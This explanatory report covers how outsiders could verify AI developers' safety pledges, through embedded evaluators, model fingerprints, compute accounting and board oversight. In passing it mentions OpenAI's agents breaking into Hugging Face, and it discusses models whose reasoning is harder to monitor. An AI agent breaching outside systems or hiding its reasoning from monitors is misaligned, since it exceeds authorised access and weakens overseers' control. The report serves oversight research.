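On transparency, the letter allows redactions only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety, and only through a time-limited process. Anthropic's narrow categories are closer to this than OpenAI's right to seek removal of "other non-public information" from Transluce's report. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious departure. It would cover a dangerous model that a developer withholds from release but uses internally, so Transluce could study that model but not publish the results. Transluce's direct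 route to the board committee, however, fits the letter well.

The letter's condition on retaliation covers lawsuits and loss of funding. Evaluators who take no fee are partly protected, but they still need the developer's permission to return, and none of the known terms bars a developer from refusing it because of a critical report.

Finally, the signatories want evaluators to have the same access as highly privileged employees, except to data belonging to customers and other third parties. METR has nearly this level of access at Anthropic, but it cannot see model architecture or legal material. OpenAI's evaluators do not have this level of access, and Transluce states that its own is not comparable to an employee's.

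Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels are a stricter test. OpenAI's short pilots probably rank near the bottom. METR's arrangement with Anthropic should rank higher, since staff can volunteer information and METR can look beyond a prepared file. But six people who cannot see everything would struggle to detect a determined effort to mislead them. Neither arrangement can reasonably be placed in the top two levels, which Brundage and colleagues considered infeasible in January.

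### Checking the company or checking the model

In a 2025 paper, Homewood and co-authors proposed third-party compliance reviews, in which an outside party assesses whether a company is following its own safety framework. The reviewer would ask for evidence that the company had met each of the framework's requirements. For OpenAI's Astra, the reviewer would ask when the company specified the required safeguards and whether it had stopped all the work it should have stopped before then.

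thezvi considers checking whether a company follows its own practices and commitments to be an embedded evaluator's main job, but notes that none of OpenAI's four pilots includes it. The pilots focus on how models behave and whether OpenAI's tests and monitors work. Apollo's question about internal use is a partial exception, because it concerns what happens inside the company. But even if a model behaved perfectly, OpenAI's staff could still use it in a way that broke a commitment.

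Release decisions are also mostly outside the pilots' scope. The planned follow-up with Transluce is more promising, since OpenAI says it would include information on how test results inform release decisions. An evaluator could then find out whether managers had ignored a bad result.

Amodei's pledge covers whether Anthropic keeps its commitments, and METR may publish on the company's practices. METR can therefore choose to examine a decision to withhold a model and see internal discussions relevant to the real reason for it. It may still have trouble confirming who is using the model, because account lists and partners' usage records could count as customer data, which METR cannot see. Anthropic could solve this by letting METR check account holders' names against the approved list while keeping their prompts and files private.

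### Objections and replies

Critics mainly complain that OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read Slack, the messaging system OpenAI's staff use. She argued that informal conversations help outsiders find out what they are missing. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also see the terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge.

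OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees and can get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's assurance work, said the evaluators were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

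OpenAI offered less than its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The lack of standards explains why a first attempt might be clumsy, but it does not explain this shortfall, because Anthropic had given METR much fuller access a month earlier. Apollo and Transluce both believe OpenAI's terms are a sensible start, and they may be right.

Mother Jones objects that OpenAI makes the final decision on much of what the evaluators examine and gives each evaluator different terms. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so there is reason to read its conclusions with some care, but announcements by Apollo and Transluce confirm most of the restrictions it describes.

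Team size is a problem at both companies. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He noted that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and that METR's six would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic acknowledges that its comparison with bank supervision is imperfect, and it expects developers to work with several evaluators at once.

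Krell is right about auditing the whole company, but verifying a single withholding commitment is a much smaller task. Two or three people with the right permissions could check a list of accounts, sample the access logs and interview the staff who run the servers. However, six evaluators responsible for every risk may never do these checks.

Gyges raises a different concern, that METR is too close to Anthropic to check it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that similar relationships would probably disqualify an accountant from an audit. METR publicly answers such doubts mostly by disclosing its ties, and also by refusing payment. Disclosure lets readers discount a report, but it does not make the reviewer less reluctant to embarrass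 a friend. Rotating in some evaluators from outside this circle would help more.

Gyges adds that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. A month after he wrote this, Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings, which answers part of the objection. The rest still applies, because METR has no legal right to be inside the company.

Commercial ties are a greater concern with other evaluators. thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable if it didn't sell. That is some evidence of independence, but a company that a developer might still want to buy has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer. Accenture's business includes helping companies and governments deploy AI, so it may benefit if they trust the technology. Anthropic presents that experience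 as an advantage, because Accenture knows how customers use AI in practice. Both points can be true, which is a reason to have Accenture test safeguards in business settings and have someone else judge whether Anthropic has kept a promise.

Non-profit evaluators that refuse developers' money need other donors, and several may end up with the same ones. If one foundation funds three evaluators, their agreement about a developer's honesty is weaker evidence than it appears, since all three may share the foundation's assumptions or avoid upsetting it. The Forum's answer is to use several organisations with differing views and to guarantee their funding even when their findings are unwelcome. A common fund like the one Koivula and Tlaie propose would reduce dependence on developers, but it would itself be a shared funder, so its managers would have to support evaluators who disagree with one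 another.

### What insiders had published by December 2026

The embedded arrangements were too new to have produced much. Transluce's staff were not due to start until early December, and according to OpenAI's announcement, the reports from all four pilots were still to come.

The most informative publication came from a separate METR project at Anthropic, which the company had arranged before Amodei's pledge. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about 15 interviews, reviewed internal data and took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models.

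METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could plausibly be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI but was very unsure of that share. In informal internal polls, employees had said that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. METR gave these answers little weight because people had answered quickly and because one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

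Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, while METR's corresponding figure was 1.9 because it included unreleased models. Inside access let METR correct the estimate in a way the public could not have.

But the public could not check the assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely and published a table of the important evidence it was and was not able to discuss. Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That is a serious reason for secrecy, but the redactions leave readers with little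 besides METR's word for the conclusion. The narrower redaction categories for the embedded team may not allow cuts on this scale, and the team's first report should help show how Anthropic interprets them.

METR's work also bears on Anthropic's commitments. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration from AI at less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public version contained nothing false, but only readers of the private version could know how close Anthropic thought it was to the threshold of two.

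Anthropic's scaling policy attaches duties to a model that plausibly accounts for a doubling in the pace of AI progress. If AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration, METR's central estimate implies that AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.8, with a range of 1.2 to 2.6. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, went further than METR's review of the August risk report and thought that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

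This is the closest any outsider has come to checking a condition in a frontier developer's promise against internal data. It still leaves open whether Anthropic has to delay anything, because under the policy that also depends on how far ahead of its rivals the company is. METR will have people inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, but confidentiality rules prevent those at Anthropic from sharing what they see with many of their METR colleagues.

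## Technical checks on whether a model is withheld or training is paused

An evaluator who works inside a company still has to decide which records to ask for. To check that a developer is withholding a model, the evaluator needs to know which model the promise covers, where the copies are and who has used them. To check a pause in training, the evaluator needs to know what the company's chips were doing instead. Ordinary record-keeping is enough for some of these checks, while others need equipment that engineers have tested only on a small scale or have yet to build.

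### Fingerprinting a withheld model

A verifier can identify a model by its cryptographic hash, or fingerprint, a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from the file containing the model's weights. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single number in the file gives a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly build a second file with the same hash. It is also infeasible to work out the weights from the hash, so a developer can share the hash without revealing them.

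In 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, listed fingerprints and model registries among the possible tools for checking agreements between states. For a single withheld model, a check could have four steps:

1. On the day it announces its decision, the developer deposits the model's fingerprint with the verifier, together with a list of approved users and of the servers that hold copies.
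2. The verifier tests the model for the dangerous capability. It first recalculates the fingerprint from the file that the developer has loaded, because the developer could otherwise supply a different model.
3. The verifier samples the access logs, which record who used the model and when, and compares them with the list of approved users.
4. Whenever the developer releases another model, the verifier calculates that model's fingerprint and compares it with the deposited one.

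Special hardware could make the second step more secure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip that run only code both sides have approved and keep each side's sensitive data hidden from the other. The same hardware could confirm that the developer deploys the weights the verifier tested. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough to withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

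In the third step, a computer can compare every account in the log with the approved list. People have to check whether an account belongs to the person named and whether a session served an approved purpose, and they can examine only a sample. If one session in 1,000 breaks the rules, a random sample of 500 sessions has about a 39 per cent chance of including at least one that does, and a sample of 3,000 has about a 95 per cent chance. The verifier has to draw the sample itself. The developer could also deposit a fingerprint of each day's log, so that it could not rewrite old entries unnoticed.

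A log covers only the servers that send it data. If someone runs a copy of the model elsewhere, the log won't show it, so the verifier also needs an account of the company's other computers.

No log reveals motive, because the entries would look the same whatever the managers' reasons were.

### When the fingerprint stops matching

If a released model's fingerprint matches the deposited one, it is the withheld model. The verifier learns very little from a mismatch, because almost any change to the weights alters the fingerprint. Developers routinely fine-tune models (train them further on a smaller set of examples) and often round the weights to make a model cheaper to run. Either step changes the fingerprint, even if the model can still do everything it could before.

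Distillation is even harder to trace. The developer trains a second model to imitate the first model's answers, so the second can gain many of the same abilities without containing any of the original weights. Harack and colleagues list distillation as one of the open-ended challenges in evaluating models.

Training records would have helped show how far GPT-6.2 Astra was a repaired version of the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, because they would show which weights OpenAI started from and whether it trained the new model on the old one's answers. A deposited fingerprint would have shown only that the two files were different.

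A developer that wants its promise to cover such descendants should therefore define them in advance, for instance as any model trained from the withheld model's weights or on its outputs. It could then keep a register of each new model's fingerprint and parent, and the verifier could check a sample of entries against the training records. This would take much more work than comparing two fingerprints and would still depend on complete records.

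### Accounting for computing power during a pause

A pause leaves no new model to examine, but training a frontier model takes a great deal of computing power, and a verifier can count the chips that supply it. The verifier can then estimate how much computing a company's chips could have done over a period, subtract the uses it can confirm, and see whether enough remains for a forbidden training run.

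Engineers measure the work in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the formula for a cloud provider to apply to each customer:

computing power used = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the work achieves. The provider would support its figure with allocation logs, billing records and usage data.

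Suppose a developer has paused its largest training run and has one cluster of 20,000 chips. Over 30 days, the cluster can supply 14.4 million chip-hours.

| Item | Chip-hours (millions) | Evidence a verifier could use |
|---|---|---|
| Total capacity | 14.4 | Purchase records and a count of the chips |
| Serving customers | 8.6 | Billing records and request logs |
| Use by staff and safety tests | 2.2 | Internal access logs |
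| Small permitted experiments | 0.9 | Training records, partly re-run |
| Repairs and idle time | 2.0 | Maintenance records and power readings |
| Unexplained | 0.7 | – |

The unexplained remainder is about 5 per cent of capacity, or roughly what 4,200 chips would use in a week. If each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and training achieves 40 per cent of it, the remainder could supply about 10²⁴ FLOP. If the paused run needs 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that is one-fiftieth of the total. The verifier can then reasonably say that the developer did not complete the run on this cluster, though the developer may have made some progress.

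The verifier also needs to check the declared uses. If the developer used its supposedly idle hours for training, the hidden total would rise from 0.7 million to 2.7 million chip-hours, or about 8 per cent of the paused run.

The amount of computing that can safely go unaccounted for depends on the promise. An amount that is trivial compared with a full training run might be more than enough to fine-tune a finished model, so a promise to stop all further work on that model is much harder to check this way. Scher and Thiergart focus on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and accept that agreements may eventually have to cover later training and the use of models.

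*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that cloud providers report twice a year to the US export control agency or to accredited auditors. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, so it could have begun and ended between two reports.

If an account of a company's chip use showed plenty of idle capacity, it would also weaken any suspicion that the company withheld a model because it was short of chips.

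### Testing the declared figures

Every entry in the account starts as the developer's own claim. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, distinguishes monitoring chips while they work, which can catch a forbidden job in progress, from auditing declared training runs, which can expose a false declaration afterwards. It compares eight proposals for controlling AI development. Four include devices that monitor chip activity, and four include cryptographic proof that a training run took place as declared.

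**Counting chips.** Inspectors can visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to show that none leave. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately wherever the owner allows it. Chips might also report their location, based on how long signals take to reach servers in known places. This works only if nobody can extract the secret key that identifies each chip.

**Measuring power.** Chips draw current in a different pattern when training a model than when running a finished one. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a sensor outside the chip to record 23.4 hours of current while the hardware was idle, training a model or running one. He fitted a detector to permitted work alone, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained forbidden training, including training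 disguised in five different ways. When training alternated with declared work, the detector found all 188 training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but at that frequency, monitors on every chip in the 20,000-chip cluster would raise about 55,000 false alarms a day. A working system would have to combine readings from many chips before anyone investigated. Kimpson also found that if the recording of supposedly permitted work already includes training, the detector may miss later training while appearing to work normally.

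Still, his results are better than earlier researchers might have expected. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought it would probably be difficult to classify work by its power use if a determined state were trying to prevent it. They thought it would be more feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code and could collect correctly labelled examples, which a cooperative company could supply.

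**Limiting the network.** Chips that train a large model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions only need to send out text. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips so that each group can serve customers but cannot efficiently join a large training run. They think this would be feasible with minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not need to see any code. If a developer accepted these limits during a pause, it would have difficulty training a large model, and any attempt would be easier to notice.

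**Re-running training.** Developers regularly save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training. A verifier can repeat the training from one checkpoint with the declared data and code, then check whether the result matches the next checkpoint, allowing for small rounding differences. If 20 of a declared experiment's 1,000 segments were false, re-running 100 chosen at random would catch at least one false segment about 88 per cent of the time, using a tenth of the experiment's original computation. During a pause, this would confirm that the permitted experiments were what the developer called them.

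Scher and Thiergart propose that the verifier do this work in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the code and data, though they call this "a tall order".

None of these methods fully solves the problem of internal use. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that if a model can do restricted research, inspectors have to know what people are using it for, and users may disguise their requests. A power meter could confirm that chips were running a finished model, but not that it was the withheld one.

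### OpenAI's perplexity figures

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published figures on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026). These figures are among the most closely guarded information a developer has about its training.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate perplexity with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". After doing this for every token (a word or part of a word) in a test set, the tester averages the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities. This average is the log-perplexity, and raising e to that power gives the perplexity. Lower values mean that the model predicts the text better. A log-perplexity of 0.99 means that the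 model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37 per cent, while 0.76 corresponds to about 47 per cent.

OpenAI's test set comes from internal code that it kept out of the models' training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerge at scores below 0.8, and Pachocki expects more between 0.68 and 0.7, though he does not know what they will be.

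*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that the score fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. At the newer rate, the score would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months. The 13 published scores do not include every model OpenAI has trained, but its chart includes one unreleased internal model.

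Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measures, that they would not cross until their ability to monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. This commitment to withhold models would have a numerical condition, making it far easier to apply than a promise to wait until risks are "sufficiently minimized".

Outsiders cannot recalculate OpenAI's scores without the private test set and the base models (the versions before later training), so they can only check whether the scores fit other evidence. gw (2026) argues in a LessWrong post, *gw's Shortform*, that the sudden improvement is consistent with public statements about OpenAI's earlier difficulties in pretraining and the arrival of two years of research at once. That makes the curve plausible, but a carefully fabricated one would also fit what people already knew.

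In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports that Microsoft ran its MAI-2 base model on the test set with OpenAI's permission and got a score of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This shows that a second company can apply the same test, but it does not confirm any of OpenAI's own scores. An embedded evaluator could check those by loading a base model with a known fingerprint and running the test.

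Even accurate scores would be an imperfect basis for a limit. Microsoft could compare its score directly because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Companies with different tokenizers would need another unit, such as bits per byte of text. A model trained on more code resembling OpenAI's may also score better without being more capable in general. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, declined to compare their experimental models by loss on a fixed dataset because they had trained the models on different data. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *PALOMA*, similarly warn against assuming that a model's perplexity on one kind of text predicts its perplexity on others.

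Perplexity also doesn't measure anything a developer does after pretraining. thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, and that nearly all the progress between them came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. A developer could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while making its models much more dangerous.

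The figures also can't be used to check OpenAI's recent pauses, because the chart dates models by when OpenAI released or evaluated them, not by when it trained them. A brief halt wouldn't show up. But by including an unreleased model, OpenAI has disclosed that a stronger system exists, so a verifier can ask about it specifically.

Anthropic had not published comparable figures. thezvi suggests that securities law may be one reason, because the company had recently sold shares to the public and was in a quiet period until 14 December.

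### How ready the methods are

These methods range from everyday business records to hardware that exists only on paper.

| Status | Methods |
|---|---|
| In use | Access logs and billing records that companies keep for their own purposes; fingerprints for confirming that nobody has altered a file; OpenAI's publication of its perplexity scores |
| Demonstrated | Detecting disguised training from the current that chips draw; running one company's model on another's private test set |
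| Proposed | Depositing a withheld model's fingerprint; routine reports of each cloud customer's computing power; limits on connections between chips; re-running frontier training in a trusted data centre |

The main feasibility studies concern treaties. Harack and colleagues concluded that states could not immediately verify rules about computation in data centres, but could do so after five years of serious effort. States would have to install purpose-built verification hardware and set up a data centre that each side had checked, where they could run calculations without exposing secrets. The study made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers could spread training across many small sites and that agreements would cover the secret work of armies and intelligence agencies.

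Scher and Thiergart similarly found that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research before they could be used. One such method is a tamper-resistant processor that sits beside an AI chip and can save copies of the chip's memory. They thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. They also found that physical access can often replace missing technology, and that interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective.

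These conclusions make a consenting company look easier to verify than a rival state. It can let inspectors in straight away, show them code and let them interview engineers. Its secrets are mostly commercial, and a confidentiality agreement can partly protect them. The paperwork need not take much work either. Belfield (2025) notes in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* that companies already know when and where they will train a model and how much computing power they expect to use. He recommends giving sensitive details only to trusted bodies such as the home government, because rivals could use them to estimate costs and release dates. A company announcing a pause could give a verifier the same details for each training run it had stopped.

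Undeclared computing power is harder to check than declared computing power. States can look for it with satellites and intelligence agencies, and they can track chips from the factory onwards, but a private verifier sees only the clusters that the company shows it. The company could authorise its cloud providers to open their records to the verifier, but this would cover only the providers it names. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* argues that cloud providers would probably have to share information with one another, since a customer could divide its work among several of them. A government could order every large provider to report what it had supplied to the company and its subsidiaries, but a private verifier could only request this information.

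## Where the comparison with elected governments fails

Someone has to act on what a verifier finds. In theories about threats between states, voters do this by removing a leader who breaks their word. Voters cannot remove the head of an AI company, so these theories apply to AI companies only if other people can act in the voters' place.

### The comparison at its strongest

When a chief executive promises to withhold a model, customers, investors, staff and officials hear the promise, and rivals, campaigners and journalists have reason to look for a breach. If one comes to light, customers may leave, investors may sell, researchers may join a competitor and the board may replace the chief executive. These people can also act faster than voters, who may wait years for an election. A researcher can resign, or a board can dismiss the chief executive, on the same day.

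The comparison holds only if the people who hear the promise want the company to keep it. Someone must also notice a breach and gain by exposing it, and the people who learn of it must be able to punish the managers. Promises to withhold a model only weakly meet the first condition, because many of a company's supporters benefit more if it releases the model early.

### Customers and investors

Most customers have little reason to object when a company breaks a promise to withhold a model, because they get a better product, though they can react strongly to other things. In late February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply the US military just after Anthropic had refused to drop limits on how the military could use its models. Many people switched from ChatGPT to Claude in protest, and within days Claude was the top free app in Apple's American store. Anthropic had dropped its pause pledge earlier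 the same week. The events were too close together to measure the effect of either, but customers clearly did not abandon Anthropic over the pledge, and many had probably never heard of it.

The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an August report that California had attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. Some of that money arrived before Anthropic dropped its pledge in February, and most of it probably arrived before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. So the total can't show how investors reacted to either event, but it gives no sign that they penalized the companies heavily.

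Shareholders in a listed company can sue if misleading statements cost them money. But if a developer secretly breaks a commitment and its profits rise, shareholders lose nothing until someone exposes the breach, and the amount they can then claim depends on how far the share price falls. Securities law may therefore increase a developer's loss from exposure, but it gives shareholders no way to discover the breach.

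### Could a board do what voters do?

Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that dictators can also suffer audience costs if three conditions hold: members of the ruling elite are able and willing to combine against the leader, they disapprove when he backs down, and foreign governments can see that the elite might remove him. Single-party states often meet these conditions. In a personalist dictatorship, where one man controls the jobs and the security services, elites find it much harder to combine. Weeks tested the argument on military disputes since the Second World War and found that democracies were not significantly better than most autocracies at making their threats believed.

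A company's board looks more like a ruling party's inner committee than an electorate. It is small, it can demand inside information, and it can dismiss the leader. Four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, unless the board resigned. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

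The staff had money at stake, because the dismissal put in doubt a sale of their shares that OpenAI was arranging at a valuation of about $86 billion. Loyalty to Altman and anger at an unexplained decision may have mattered as much. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, by a venture capitalist, cites the episode as a sign that AI researchers hold unusual power, since few people can do their work and the best earn $5 million or more a year. It does show this, but the staff used their power to defeat the only body that could dismiss the chief executive.

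OpenAI's board therefore met only part of Weeks' first condition, because the directors could act together but could not make their decision last. They also failed to meet the third, because outsiders could not tell from their brief explanation what conduct would get a chief executive fired. A law firm reviewed the decision and reported in March 2024 that it had not arisen from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, so the case is poor evidence of whether a board will punish a broken safety promise.

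Helen Toner's part in the dispute is more relevant. Altman had reprimanded her, a director, over the CSET paper. A director has the inside knowledge that an informative critic needs, but the executive she was supposed to supervise objected when she spoke publicly.

Regulators later gave OpenAI's directors a more specific power, to halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. In September 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware were reviewing the company's plan to restructure, and The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025) noted that they could complicate or perhaps stop it. Former employees had asked them to block it in an open letter, which Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* describes. The states let the restructuring go ahead that October on several conditions,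 one of which gave the power to halt releases to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee.

This committee comes closer to the elite that Weeks described. It can stop a release without dismissing anyone, which gives the staff less reason to revolt, and it can hear directly from an evaluator such as Transluce. But it meets in private, so outsiders cannot easily judge how willing it is to use its power. In September 2026 the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI about the committee and about why the company had deployed Astra after acknowledging that Astra would be harder to monitor. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) reports that more than 50 organisations asked California to revisit the whole settlement because they thought it did not adequately protect the company's charitable mission.

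Boards at other developers vary as much as Weeks' autocracies. Anthropic set up a trust to choose a majority of its directors. The trust's members hold no shares in the company, but the original terms let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust's powers. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so the directors cannot remove him against his will. Outsiders should therefore give more weight to a promise from a company whose directors can overrule its chief executive, provided those directors also want the promise kept.

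### The July letter and what staff risk

Employees often know more than directors do, and they care about more than profit. In July 2026 they appeared to form an opposition across the industry when more than 1,000 of them signed a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warned that AI capabilities might advance beyond people's ability to understand or control them, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

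One copy of the letter lists 1,171 signatories. Jasmine Wang, who worked on OpenAI's safety team, later put the number at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8 to 10 per cent of all staff at frontier developers. If she is right, those developers employ roughly 14,000 to 17,000 people, and about nine in ten did not sign.

Signing also required little defiance. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and that Anthropic posted in support. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI told CNN it agreed with potentially pacing development. Unlike an opposition party, which gives up an advantage when it praises a policy the government already supports, employees who agree with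 their managers give up nothing. The letter also accused no company of breaking a promise.

The letter is more informative about how long promises last. Its signatories, some of whom run the companies concerned, say that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likewise describes a growing agreement that it is too risky for any developer to stop alone. A chief executive who signs such a statement gives outsiders a reason to doubt his own company's unilateral promises.

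Staff who go beyond such a letter can lose their jobs. Much of their pay comes as shares that they receive only if they stay, and foreign researchers who lose their jobs may also lose the right to remain in the country. OpenAI's exit agreements once allowed the company to cancel the vested shares of former employees who criticised it. The company dropped those terms in May 2024 after Vox published them. Weeks later, current and former employees of several developers made their demands in a letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat printed in full. Senator Schatz's office also asked OpenAI about its policies against retaliation and whether it let independent experts test its models before release.

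Some people speak up anyway, usually as they leave. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that some AI researchers thought their products might wipe out humanity. The same month, David Robinson quit OpenAI's safety systems team and published an article in The Atlantic criticising the company's "unimpeded optimism", according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). Giving up a well-paid job is evidence that a critic is sincere. But resigning also ends the critic's access to the company, so they can't say whether it later broke a promise.

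Staff could act together instead. Ordinary unions are poorly suited to this, because American law gives them little right to bargain over business strategy and lets employers permanently replace people who strike over pay or conditions. A group of researchers could promise in advance to resign if the company released a particular model before meeting its published conditions. An outside body could keep the names confidential, tell managers how many had signed and decide whether the company had met the conditions. Managers would face a penalty large enough to matter, though they might doubt that the signatories would give up their shares.

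### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face breach. All three wanted developers to preserve their ability to monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces as it works.

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account. In August, Balesni helped write a proposal that companies not pursue designs that hide a model's reasoning. He said he shared a version without company secrets with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who was also helping METR, after OpenAI authorised the conversation. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that revealed less of its reasoning,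 and OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Investigators asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Greenblatt. A week later, OpenAI called them to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

The researchers deny leaking confidential information, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the article. Korbak said OpenAI told him only verbally, and without details, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reprinted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said the company thought he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She said that the company had given her the access for recruiting, that she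 had asked it to remove the access nearly a year earlier, and that she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it.

OpenAI replied that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described. It also said that it does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* quotes the statement at length. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that the use of Signal was not the sole reason for the firings and that it had no problem with Wang's email access itself. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three.

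Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company would have good reason to keep the details private whether it had dismissed people for mishandling secrets or had used a minor breach as a pretext. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi writes that most outside commentators believed the researchers because of OpenAI's past conduct. That is a reasonable starting point, but the company's reputation does not show what was on the phones. An independent reviewer who could read the investigation file might settle the question.

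The dismissals could silence other staff whichever account is true. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties. He has an interest in saying so, but employees who don't know what the three did wrong cannot easily avoid doing the same. The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations, though thezvi points out that it would have said so whether or not it meant to follow them.

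The researchers worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal to stop working with METR, but in November it announced a new agreement with METR and three other evaluators. However, a nervous employee would probably not approach Apollo's evaluators uninvited, because the evaluators would have to tell OpenAI before continuing the conversation.

### Who gains by exposing a breach

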